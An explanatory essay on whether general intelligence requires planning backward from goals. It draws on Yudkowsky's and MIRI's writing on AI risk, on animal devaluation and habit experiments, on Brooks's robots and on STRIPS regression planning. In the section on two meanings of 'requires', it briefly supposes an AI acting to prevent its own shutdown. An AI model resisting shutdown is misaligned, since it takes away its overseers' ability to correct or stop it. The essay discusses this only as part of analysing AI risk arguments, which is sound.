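# Planning backward from goals, and whether general intelligence requires it

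## The claim that intelligence means reasoning backward from a goal

Planning backward means starting from a desired result and working out what must happen just before it, then what must happen before that, until one reaches a step one can take now. A traveller who must be at the airport by nine works out which train to catch, then when to leave the house, then when to set the alarm. Computer programs were planning like this by the early 1960s, and psychologists study how far people and other animals do it. Some writers on AI risk hold that backward planning is necessary for general intelligence (competence across many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones), that it put humans far ahead of other animals, and that it is what would make an advanced AI dangerous.

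The best known of these writers is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He has put forward several versions of the idea since 2002, and backward reasoning has gradually become less important in them.

### The basic terms

Anna has almost no milk left and wants some for tomorrow's breakfast. Milk on the table tomorrow morning is her *goal state*, a condition of the world that an agent (whatever does the acting) represents and acts to bring about. What she knows about shops, opening hours and buses is part of her *world model*, the internal information she uses to predict what follows from an action in a given state. She is *planning* if she uses this model to work out the consequences of her options before she acts. She can plan by *forward search*, reasoning from her current situation to what could follow, or by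 *backward search*, reasoning from the milk on the table to what would have to come before it.

She might also get her milk with no planning at all. Suppose she stops at the corner shop on the way home whenever the carton felt light that morning. A rule like that, from situations to actions, is a *policy*, and she could have picked it up by *model-free learning*: stopping there has paid off before, so she does it again, without predicting anything. The difference shows on the evening the shop closes for repairs. With only the rule, Anna walks up to a locked door. With a world model she can work out where else to go. (A policy describes what an agent does in each situation, whatever produces the behaviour, so planners have policies too.)

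### Four tests of a mental model

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) set out a theory of what a human or artificial mind needs. Near the start, he writes that a mind intelligent "in the fully human sense" must be able to change things around it by "reasoning backward from a mental image of the desired outcome" until it has a picture of what to do. For intelligence without that qualifier, the preceding sentence requires only that the organism choose between futures by choosing actions for their results. A creature that compared three options and took the best would meet that requirement.

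The second part of the paper turns these remarks into four tests, each harder than the last. Yudkowsky calls them bindings, meaning ties between a model and the thing it models.

A *sensory* binding is a match between the model and the world. Anna pictures a nearly empty carton in her fridge door, and there is one. Yudkowsky puts little weight on this alone, because an observer can read a match into almost anything. In a *predictive* binding, the model correctly predicts what will happen. Anna expects the carton to be empty by breakfast, and it is. For a *decisive* binding, she must use the model to predict the results of several possible actions (going to the corner shop, going to the supermarket, staying at home) and take the one with the best predicted result.

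Backward reasoning comes in with the *manipulative* binding. Both shops have closed, so none of Anna's ready options works. She pictures milk on the table, asks what could put it there, thinks of a neighbour who always has some, realises she must ask before the neighbour goes to bed, and picks up the phone. She invented this action to fit the outcome rather than choosing it from a list.

Yudkowsky separates decision from manipulation because of the number of options. A mind can check twenty possible actions one at a time. But there are about ten trillion sequences of ten such actions, and a continuous quantity, such as how long to heat the milk, has too many possible values to check one by one. He argues that the mind can't test every option in these cases, so it needs a way to turn the goal into smaller goals or into actions. The simplest way is backward chaining, another name for backward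 search. The mind looks for a belief of the form "A brings about B" in which B matches the goal. A may then become a *subgoal*, an intermediate state worth seeking because it makes the goal reachable.

In the body of the paper, though, Yudkowsky claims less for backward chaining than the opening suggests. He says it is not the only form of manipulation. An agent can also find subgoals by reasoning forward from available actions, or by tweaking an action and noting which tweaks bring the result closer to the goal. Finding a route to the goal also doesn't settle whether to take it. Ringing the neighbour at midnight might produce milk but lose a friend. He ranks backward chaining above *exhaustive* forward search, but he makes no case there against a much stronger method, forward search that skips unpromising branches.

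The same paper opens by criticizing the search for a single essence of intelligence, which Yudkowsky blames for AI's earlier failures. He calls inventing a subgoal "an exclamation mark at the end of a very long sentence", and most of what comes before it is perception, concepts and learned beliefs. So "intelligence means reasoning backward" overstates the 2002 position, which is that a full human intelligence must be able to reason backward, among many other things.

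He also distinguishes planning from prediction. Prediction usually runs forward from a definite state of the world, while planning often runs backward from a goal. Prediction can use any reliable sign of an outcome, but planning requires knowing what would cause it. Anna can predict from the lit sign in the shop window that she can buy milk, but switching the sign on herself would not get her any. Planning also depends on whether acting would make a difference. If her flatmate will bring milk home regardless, Anna can safely predict that there will be milk at breakfast, but she has no reason to go and buy it.

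### Chains that cross domains

Arbital was an online reference site that carried much of Yudkowsky's later thinking about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Its entry *Consequentialist cognition* starts from a broader idea than backward chaining. It defines *consequentialist reasoning* as doing X because one forecasts that X will lead to an outcome one prefers. (This is different from the ethical theory called consequentialism.) Such reasoning requires forecasting the outcome of each option, preferring some outcomes to others, and choosing accordingly. The entry describes backward chaining as "one particular way" of doing this. A chess program that searches forward through moves and replies also counts as fully consequentialist, though only about chess.

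On this account, human reasoning differs because its chains of consequences cross from one domain to another. In Arbital's example, a person makes a chess move that wins a game, wins the tournament, rents a car with the prize money, and drives to the supermarket for milk. A chess program predicts only what happens on the board. An AI that could learn many domains and reason across them would, in Arbital's phrase, "start to be a consequentialist about the real world".

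The example is a good illustration, but it doesn't show whether the ability comes from the planning procedure or from the knowledge it uses. Each link requires knowledge of a different subject: the rules of chess, the habits of tournament organisers, the car rental business. With a world model that covered all of them, the same search procedure would work across domains unchanged. So if the human advantage is planning across domains in this way, it could come as much from people's broad knowledge of causes and effects as from any special gift for planning.

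Arbital also uses the term *pseudoconsequentialists* for systems that get some of the effect of reasoning backward from a goal without doing the reasoning. A program that learned to play the video game Pong may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves. It may just repeat whatever won before, which is model-free learning, but its moves still look chosen in order to win. Arbital's larger example is natural selection, which optimises without foresight. These systems resemble ones that reason from goals only while the environment stays much as it was.

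### Prediction and steering

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would end human life. They define intelligence by the work it does. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, compares this to defining an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is bringing about some outcomes rather than others. Steering includes planning, decision-making, design and getting around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish steers very well within chess, while the stock market predicts share prices better than almost any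 individual.

"Steering" combines two of the four tests of 2002, decision and manipulation. The definition no longer mentions an image of the outcome or working backward from it. The central point is now that steering can be directed at any outcome. Good predictors converge because their predictions are all checked against the same reality, but two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war can want opposite results. Both have *instrumental capability*, the ability to find means that bring about a chosen end, whatever the end is.

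Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that predicting well requires steering. To predict the physical world well, someone has to devise theories, design experiments, and change plans halfway through building an apparatus when it turns out to need stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next is a small act of steering. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review of the book, replies that this shows only that systems that do not act cannot make some predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would predict better than one that could not, but it still would not control the weather. This objection is fair, because a system can steer an experiment without steering much else, but it does not refute the narrower point that the best predictors would have to plan something.

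The reviewer also observes that markets both predict and steer, so they meet the book's definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could readily accept this. But a market has no picture of the outcome it produces, so "steering" must mean something other than the ability the 2002 paper described.

### Three claims that people run together

The *necessity claim* is that general intelligence requires planning toward represented goal states. MIRI came close to this claim recently when, in making the case for alarm, it wrote that solving problems over a long time horizon "is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". The *comparative claim* is that humans outdo other animals because their plans are longer and cross domains. The *danger claim* is that planning toward goals is the ability that would make an AI dangerous, chiefly because many harmful intermediate strategies are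 useful for the vast majority of final goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Instrumental Convergence*.

The comparative, necessity and danger claims often appear together. Arbital combines the comparative and danger claims by tracing the human capacity to be dangerous to the ability to think of a future and plan a way there. The MIRI paper *Misalignment and Catastrophe* links danger to necessity instead. It argues that an AI must reach some level of goal-directedness and general capability to do certain hard tasks, and that this level is enough for catastrophe if the AI's goals are wrong. In the book review *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, the reviewer quotes that argument and finds it coherent. The reviewer also likes the split between prediction and steering, but has quite different intuitions about which tasks need such an AI, and admits that neither side can do much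 better than exchange comparisons.

None of the three claims follows from the others. If planning is necessary for general intelligence, chimpanzees might still plan about as well as people do, with language and accumulated culture explaining the human lead, and an AI that plans might still be harmless because its goals are modest or its means limited. If only the comparative claim holds, planning explains how humans got ahead of other apes, but a machine might reach the same breadth without it, perhaps by drawing on an enormous stock of learned responses, and the worst danger might then come from the people using it. The danger claim could also be true without the other two. A program that planned only attacks on computer networks could do great harm without being general, whatever explains human success.

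So evidence has to be matched to the claim it bears on. An experiment on how far ahead apes can plan is relevant to the comparative claim but hardly to the danger claim.

### Two meanings of "requires"

The necessity claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that a generally intelligent system must *behave as if* it planned, reaching its outcomes from many starting points and despite obstacles. Or it could mean that the system must plan *internally*, which involves representing a goal state, consulting a world model and searching for actions.

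The 2002 paper discusses mental images, so its claim is plainly about internal processes, while the book's is mostly about behaviour. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that when they say an AI "wants" something, they mean it will behave as though it does, steering reliably toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They treat whether it has feelings as a separate question. On this reading, the necessity claim is hard to deny but not very informative, because solving long and varied problems in an uncooperative world more or less consists of reaching outcomes despite obstacles. MIRI's "essentially the same thing" is nearly true by definition in this way. The internal reading could more easily be proved wrong, since researchers could in principle examine the inside of a very capable system and find no planning.

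In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that broad competence should push a mind toward an internal model of the world and a way to search for plans. They compare a driver who has memorised turns, such as a sharp left at the gas station, with one who has learned the street map and can plot new routes. The second driver can handle new journeys much sooner. They add that the shift is gradual, and that small amounts of imagination and planning help animals long before anything like human thought develops.

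This argument from efficiency gives a good reason to expect planning inside general systems, but it does not show that they require it. The easier memorising is, the weaker the argument becomes, since a driver who had memorised a billion routes would seldom need the map.

The behavioural reading may not be enough to support the danger claim. An AI that acts to prevent its own shutdown poses the same problem for the people trying to shut it down whether or not it consulted a world model. But the danger claim depends on the AI succeeding in unfamiliar situations, and a system that merely repeats what worked may fail there, since the Pong player's success depended on a stable environment. Success in ordinary conditions doesn't show which kind of system one has. Anna comes home with milk on every normal evening whether she follows her rule or uses her world model, and someone would have to close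 the shop or look inside her head to find out which.

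## Behaviour that reaches goals without representing them

For well over a century, naturalists and psychologists have tested animals in the way that closing the shop tests Anna. They find an animal doing something useful, change the world so that the action no longer helps, and watch whether the animal carries on. If it does, it was probably not working from a goal state, and something else must have fitted its behaviour to the result. The main candidates are natural selection, which shapes a species over many generations; instinct, which each animal inherits as a result of that selection; and model-free learning, which works within a single life.

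### Natural selection

Yudkowsky illustrates selection with a male squirrel eating a nut. The squirrel turns part of the nut into fat, lives on the fat through the winter, mates, and has offspring that carry half his genes. He knows about none of this except the nut, but selection only requires that each step actually leads to the next. Squirrels with a stronger taste for nuts left more offspring, so the taste spread.

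Selection changes a population's genes according to which members reproduced, provided the members differ in ways they can pass on. Because the process runs on actual consequences, it can exploit chains of cause and effect that no squirrel could follow and that many people find hard. But selection is slow. By Yudkowsky's figures, a simple helpful mutation needs hundreds of generations to spread through a gene pool, and complicated machinery needs thousands or even millions. Squirrels can't evolve knowledge of where the nut trees are, because the trees die before that knowledge could spread.

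The lack of foresight shows when the environment changes quickly. Arbital's example is birth control. Selection favoured human sexual desire because it led to children. Contraception broke that link, but the desire remained. A planner whose goal was to have descendants would have changed its behaviour as soon as it understood what birth control pills did.

Arbital also points out that selection for reproduction, which has no foresight, eventually produced people, who do plan. It raises the possibility that machines could also come to plan if people optimise them hard enough.

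### Instinct

An instinct produces an action in response to a cue, and natural selection has matched the two. A leaking dam usually makes a noise, and a beaver that hears running water piles sticks and mud where the noise comes from. In the 1960s the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson played recordings of running water to captive beavers, and they built on the loudspeaker although no water was escaping. An experimenter can expose an instinct in this way, by supplying the cue without the situation that normally comes with it. A beaver that represented a full pond and knew what empties ponds would have had no reason to bury a loudspeaker. But beavers must respond to more than sound, since they have also plugged pipes that drained water silently.

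The digger wasp is a more famous but weaker case. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it home as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches while she was inside, she brought it back to the entrance and again went down alone. He did this forty times to one wasp, and she responded the same way each time. The story later became a favourite of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's genus *Sphex*, for behaviour that seems thoughtful but is mechanical.

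In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) went back to the original reports and found that the results had been mixed from the start. Fabre himself had also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on several days, and she broke the routine after four to seven removals. Other species repeated the routine for three or four rounds, or for as many as twenty. In the most systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve repeated the routine every time, ten broke it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

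The repetition may also serve a purpose. Some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, and Brockmann thought the routine helped keep prey from jamming in the tunnel. Wasps can also improvise. One wasp nesting on a steep slope lost her caterpillar six times while turning to grab it. On the seventh try she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and braked it with her legs as she turned.

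None of this shows that the wasp plans, because an animal that varies its movements until something works will also escape the loop eventually. So although a wasp that repeats a pointless visit fifteen times is probably not checking whether the visit serves any purpose, a wasp that stops could have done so for several reasons.

### Model-free learning

Instincts suit cues that stay reliable for thousands of years, but an animal has to learn about anything that changes faster. Yudkowsky argues that selection made this learning possible without requiring the animal to understand digestion. It gave animals a way to detect calories and a tendency to eat more of whatever tasted like their last source of them. Because selection had already linked calories to offspring, the animal only has to learn which tastes predict calories. This fails when food is no longer scarce, because the animal keeps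 eating and nothing in it tracks the effect on offspring.

The simplest rule for learning of this kind keeps one number for each action, an estimate of how well the action pays:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the gap between what the animal got and what it expected. The learning rate α, a fraction between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap each experience closes. Suppose a rat presses a lever for food pellets worth 10 each, α is 0.5, and the value of pressing starts at 0. The first pellet raises the value to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5, the second to 7.5 and the third to 8.75. Each pellet halves the remaining distance to 10, so after n pellets the value is 10 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

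This rule strengthens or weakens the tendency to repeat an action based on its reward. The number 8.75 does not record what the reward was, so either pellets or sugar water could have produced it.

Suppose someone feeds the rat pellets in its home cage, far from the lever, and then makes the rat sick, so that it comes to dislike the pellets. The rule changes the value of pressing only when the rat presses and something follows. The rat has not pressed the lever since getting sick, so the value is still 8.75, and back at the lever it should press as readily as before. The value falls once the rat presses, gets a pellet and finds it disgusting. If a pellet is now worth −10, one such experience lowers the value to 8.75 + 0.5 × (−10 − 8.75) = −0.625.

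The rule can also learn sequences, and here it begins to look like foresight. Where an action brings no immediate reward, the learner uses the value of the next step instead. In a maze with two turns and food worth 10 at the end, the values develop like this:

| Run | Value of the early turn | Value of the final turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |

On the first run, the final turn still has no value when the rat reaches it, so the early turn's value doesn't increase. On the next run, the early turn's value moves halfway to 5. Value spreads back from the food by one turn per run. The outcome resembles backward chaining, since the early turn becomes attractive because of where it leads, but the rat has to run the maze again each time value spreads back another turn.

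Real animals seem to store values in something like this way, and sometimes follow them even when what they know favours another choice. In *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, Seed, Clayton and colleagues describe starlings that learned to peck a blue key when hungry and a red key when partly fed. Food arrived 15 seconds after a peck at the blue key and 10 seconds after one at the red. In a later test the birds preferred the slower blue key, even though the timing of their pecks showed that they knew both delays. Food had been worth more to them when they were hungry, and the blue key kept that higher value.

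### Making the food unpleasant

Psychologists use two criteria for *goal-directed action*, which Seed and colleagues set out and credit to Anthony Dickinson. The *goal criterion* requires behaviour to change as soon as the value of its outcome changes, even if the animal has never experienced the action leading to the changed outcome. The *instrumental criterion* requires behaviour to depend on the causal link between action and outcome, so that the animal can alter or drop the action when the link breaks. Anna meets the goal criterion if she stops liking milk and that evening walks past the corner shop where she usually buys it, and the instrumental criterion if she walks past because she has heard that the shop no longer stocks milk. A *habit*, by contrast, is a learned response that persists even when the animal no longer wants the outcome.

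Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, applied the goal criterion in an experiment. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. The usual method is to inject lithium chloride, which makes a rat ill after eating. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced nothing, a procedure called *extinction*. The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the controls, whether the two foods had come on separate days or alternated within each session. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so general queasiness can't explain the difference.

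Withholding the food is essential to the argument. If the rats had received pellets during the test, they could have used the simple rule to learn that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without pellets, every press counts as a reward of 0, so the value of pressing falls from 8.75 to 4.375 and keeps halving in both groups. The difference between the groups must therefore come from something the rule lacks, a memory that this lever gives that food.

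*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then became ill once. The rats pressed less afterwards only if they had tasted the sugar water again in the meantime. The tasting did not involve the lever, so the simple learning rule still fails to explain the result. But a fully rational planner would have left the lever alone without another taste, because it would have combined the facts that the lever gives sugar water and that illness followed sugar water. The rats apparently had to find out how the sugar water now tasted before they could use what they knew about the lever.

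Robert Rescorla got a different result: one bout of illness reduced the response without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the distance between the action and the food explained the difference. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in a fixed order, with half the rats learning each order. Eight rats received lithium, which made them ill, right after a session with sugar water, and eight received it six hours later, too late to spoil the taste. In an extinction test the next day, the rats that had fallen ill at once performed the second action, the one just before the sugar water, less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats fell ill at once and half of them then tasted sugar water again. The extra taste reduced the first action and made no difference to the second.

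Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes govern the two actions. Pavlovian conditioning explains much of the action close to the food. Cues associated with food attract the animal, and they stop attracting it when the food turns bad. Further away, the rat relies on its remembered experience of what the food is worth. So a response can meet the goal criterion without the animal understanding that its action causes anything, which is why Dickinson also needs the instrumental criterion.

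### How long training changes the result

Rats that have pressed a lever for food long enough tend to keep pressing it even when they no longer want the food. Adams reported this soon after the 1981 experiments, and the finding led to the textbook account of how habits form, in which an animal first acts to get the outcome but, with repetition, comes to respond to the situation alone.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, reproduced the effect in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, which lasted two days for some mice and seven for others, a drink became available about every 30 seconds. Before one test the mice could drink their fill of the flavour they had worked for, and before another they could drink the other flavour. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after drinking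 the flavour that the lever used to give. The overtrained mice pressed about equally in both tests.

The same mice also faced a version of the instrumental criterion. The drink now arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and any press restarted the wait, so the best policy was not to press. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks as a result. When the researchers used a drug to reduce activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, overtrained mice again responded to changes in the drink's value and in what pressing did. This suggests the knowledge had survived the long training and the habit had been overriding it.

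The shift from goal-directed action to habit is less regular than the textbook account implies. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, and later gave the 16-day group another 15 days of training and a second test. Devaluing the reward reduced pressing in the middle stage of training, but not in the initial or late stages. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it when they had already had some. This may be partly because their rewards depended on how many times they pressed, and schedules based on elapsed time produce insensitivity to devaluation more readily. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* found that the result can depend on which behaviour is measured.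 After long training, mice went on pressing the lever for a food they had developed an aversion to, but they licked less and checked the food tray less.

A brain might keep both methods because each has its uses. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* presents a computer model of the choice between them, in which using a stored value is faster but working out the outcome is more accurate. The stored value is usually good enough in a stable world.

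The effect of long training has been very hard to reproduce in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found that people who trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who trained for one day did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failed attempts to produce habits by repetition.

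In one of them, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. On average, the students responded 74 per cent less to the signal that was now harmless and only 2 per cent less to the other, with no significant difference between the practice groups. Using unpleasant noises instead of shocks, and up to 96 trials per signal, gave similar results, as did a task with imaginary coins, some of which lost their value in a "stock market crash". De Wit and colleagues also repeated the Tricomi experiment twice, in New York and in Amsterdam. In New York, the three-day group averaged 8,642 key presses and the one-day group 1,897, but the three-day group was no more inclined to keep working for the unwanted snack.

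Two later groups of researchers, which also failed to find an effect of training, noticed that many participants kept pressing even after one day. They proposed that the task creates habits too quickly for more practice to strengthen them. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that some participants who were full of chocolate may still have wanted to win some for later, which would make their pressing goal-directed. They replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds that stood for money, and told 107 students after training that gold would now cost them money. Most of the students adjusted sharply, including 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days and 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. Students who rated gold as less unpleasant after the announcement tended to adjust less. That correlation was only 0.32, and the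 correlations in the two earlier datasets were weaker still, so incomplete devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits but not all of them. The fast-habit explanation, however, doesn't easily account for the finding that more practice made people, if anything, more flexible.

People can overrule a habit when they have time to think, but practised responses do slip out when experimenters force them to answer very quickly. Even this evidence is unsettled, because *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports divergent results from two ways of testing people at speed. The other standard test has not solved the problem. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed the task so that responding prevented the reward, and this did not reveal habits either. The safest conclusion is that people given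 time and clear instructions usually act on what they currently want, even after thousands of repetitions. These experiments do not measure how much of daily life happens under those conditions.

### Learning a maze for no reward

A rat that passes the devaluation test knows what a lever produces. In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published evidence that rats can also learn a layout before they have any use for it. Their rats ran a maze with 14 choice points once a day. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. Another never found food and improved only a little. A third group first found food on day 11, and on day 12 it made about as few wrong turns as the group that had always been fed. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, because the rats had learned the layout before their behaviour showed it.

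The simple rule predicts much slower learning, because the food on day 11 would raise the value of only the final turn. Value would then spread back one turn per run, so the first turn would gain nothing until the fourteenth rewarded run. A variant of the rule that rewards every recent choice at once would be faster, but it would also reward the wrong turns the rat had taken that day. The rats improved so much overnight that they must already have known a good deal about which alleys led where, and the food gave them a reason to use that knowledge.

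Tolman took such results as evidence for a *cognitive map*, a stored layout that an animal can consult, which would be a world model for places. The experiment is good evidence that the rats stored something like that, but much weaker evidence that they searched it before they moved. In 1993 Peter Dayan described a learning method that falls between the map and the simple rule. For each place, the learner stores how often it goes on to reach every other place. When food turns up somewhere, the places that usually lead to it gain value at once, with no search. This learner would show latent learning and could also pass a devaluation test. It would do badly when a familiar passage closed, because its stored expectations would still include the old route, whereas an animal that searched a map could work out a detour. Better evidence on whether rats search comes from recordings of the hippocampus,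 where cells sometimes replay stretches of a route.

An animal can also have a map of its surroundings without understanding cause and effect. Seed and colleagues discuss honeybees that lose their way, recognise a landmark, and fly directly home along a route they have never flown before. This looks like more than a trained response, but they doubt that the bee knows that flying this course will *cause* it to reach the hive, since it probably has no concept of cause. If they are right, the bee has part of what planning requires (a goal location and a model of space) but lacks the general knowledge of cause and effect it would need to plan anything except a flight.

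### Brooks's case against internal models

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that AI researchers were mistaken to build their systems around internal models of the world. He based part of his argument on the pace of evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could move about, sense their surroundings and stay alive, but only a small fraction of that time to get from those animals to people who reason and talk. Brooks inferred that sensing and acting are the hard part, and that reasoning must be fairly simple once they are in place.

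Brooks also built robots out of layers that each ran directly from sensors to motors, whereas conventional designs turned sensor readings into a central model, planned in the model, and then acted. The bottom layer of one robot steered it away from obstacles, a layer above made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. No part of the robot held a map or a plan. He thought the world was its own best model because it is always up to date, so a robot does better to look at the world than to maintain a copy of it.

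Herbert, a robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. One behaviour moved it toward things that looked like tables, and another turned it to face things that looked like cans. The arm reached out whenever the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. These behaviours hardly communicated with each other. If a person handed Herbert a can, the hand closed on it and the arm drew back. No part of the robot represented having a can, although an onlooker would say that it wanted one.

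Herbert shows that a sequence of useful steps is not good evidence of a plan. But its design is weak when the relevant fact cannot be sensed. In the extinction test of 1981, the rats that pressed less and the rats that pressed more faced the same box and the same lever, and neither group got any food. The groups differed in what had happened to them elsewhere, which they could not sense in the box. To act on that difference, a rat had to remember information about an absent food and connect it to the lever. For rats, then, the devaluation results contradict the strongest version of Brooks's case, that purposeful behaviour never depends on an internal model.

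Brooks's stated conclusion was milder. He held that representation is the wrong basis for the bulkiest parts of an intelligent system, which leaves room for it in the rest. *Brooks*, a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, focuses on the rest, objecting that memory, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts and therefore representations. Taking advice is a particularly good example, because a rule that learns only from rewards cannot learn from a sentence. The students in Málaga read one sentence about gold costing them money, and most of them changed what they did before losing anything.

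The devaluation results are consistent with much of Brooks's milder position. Most behaviour, even in people, could still run on direct links from perception to action. Nor do the results show that general intelligence requires a world model, a claim that some theorists have tried to prove mathematically. The test also requires very little of the animal, since a rat can pass by remembering which food the lever gives and how that food last tasted. Getting from a chess tournament to a carton of milk takes many more steps, which the planner has to find in the right order.

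## How a search backward from a goal works

Anna wants to post a letter. She has the letter and a bank card, but no stamp and no cash to buy one. To plan what she should do, a computer program has to be told what each action requires and what it changes. Many planning programs use a notation called STRIPS, which dates from about 1970. For each action, it lists the *preconditions* (facts that must hold before anyone can take the action), the facts the action adds and the facts it deletes.

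| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw cash | has card | has cash | none |
| Buy a stamp | has cash | has stamp | has cash |
| Post the letter | has letter, has stamp | letter posted | has letter, has stamp |

(In this example, a stamp costs all the cash Anna draws.)

A backward search starts with the set of facts that make up the goal, g. It picks an action that adds at least one of these facts and deletes none of them, and then works out what must hold just before that action. This step is *regression*, and Haslum (2011), in *Improving Heuristics Through Relaxed Search*, writes it as:

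new g = (g − facts added) ∪ preconditions

The minus sign removes facts from the set, and ∪ merges two sets. If every fact in the new set is true, Anna can take the action, and every fact in the old set will be true afterwards. The search ends when every fact in the set is already true.

Anna's goal is {letter posted}. Only posting the letter achieves that, so posting is the last step, and the goal is replaced by what posting requires, {has letter, has stamp}. She has no stamp, and buying one requires cash, so the set becomes {has letter, has cash}. Drawing cash requires a card, which gives {has letter, has card}. Both of those are already true, so the search stops. The search found the steps in reverse order, so the plan is to draw cash, buy a stamp and post the letter.

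The rule about deleted facts matters if Anna also wants cash for the bus afterwards. Regressing {letter posted, has cash} through posting gives {has letter, has stamp, has cash}. Buying the stamp can't come immediately before posting, because it would use up the cash. The search has to go back through drawing cash, then buying the stamp, then drawing cash again. The plan therefore has four steps: Anna draws cash, buys the stamp, draws cash again and posts the letter.

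### Differences and trees of subgoals

*Means-ends analysis* is an older and looser way of working from a goal. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built it into the General Problem Solver, a program meant to handle many kinds of problem. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes the program, which compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action is possible, the program applies it to its model of the situation and compares again. If not, making the action possible becomes a subgoal, which the program treats in the same way.

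For Anna, the difference is that the letter is in her hand and not in the post. Posting it would remove this difference, but she needs a stamp to post it and cash to buy the stamp. She can withdraw cash now, so the program applies that action in its model and continues from a situation in which she has cash. Even this early planner therefore mixed the two directions, setting subgoals backward from the goal and applying actions forward from the current situation.

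Dealing with one difference at a time can waste effort. *6.3 Regression Planning*, part of an AI textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, describes a robot with two goals: Sam should no longer want coffee, and the robot should be holding coffee. If the robot fetches its own coffee first, it will give that coffee to Sam and have to fetch another. Regression gets the order right from the start. Delivering coffee leaves the robot empty-handed, so the last action must be picking up coffee.

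There are often several ways to reach a subgoal, and an *AND/OR tree* records them. A subgoal is an OR node because any one of the actions below it is enough, while an action is an AND node because it requires all of the subgoals below it. Anna can get a stamp by buying one *or* borrowing one from her flatmate, but to post the letter she needs the stamp *and* the letter. If her flatmate is out, she can still buy a stamp. *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems* (Olieslagers, Bnaya and colleagues, 2024) uses these trees to model how people solve Rush Hour, a puzzle with sliding cars.

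James Slagle first used these trees in a program that solved calculus integrals. One can integrate a sum by integrating every term, so the terms form an AND. For a difficult term, any of several substitutions might work, so the substitutions form an OR.

Splitting a goal like this makes each part easier to think about, but the parts can conflict. If Anna needs a stamp and an envelope and has cash for only one, she can complete either branch of the tree but not both. A planner therefore has to check that the branches work together.

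### Counting the sequences

Suppose there are 10 possible actions at every step and the shortest plan has 6 steps. A forward search that tries everything may examine a million (10⁶) sequences, and so may a backward search with 10 options per step. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) notes that the worst case is the same in both directions.

A *bidirectional search* works forward from the present and backward from the goal at the same time. For a 6-step plan with 10 options per step, each half covers 3 steps, so together they examine about 2 × 10³, or 2,000, sequences. With b options per step and a plan of k steps, the number of sequences falls from about b^k to about 2b^(k/2). *Behavioral Signatures of Backward Planning in Animals* (Afsardeir and Keramati, 2018) gives the example of finding a route to a concert across the city. A forward search with limited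 memory may stop before it gets near the venue, but adding a second search from the venue can nearly double the distance covered. Bidirectional search works best when only a few places are worth reaching and the planner knows which ones they are.

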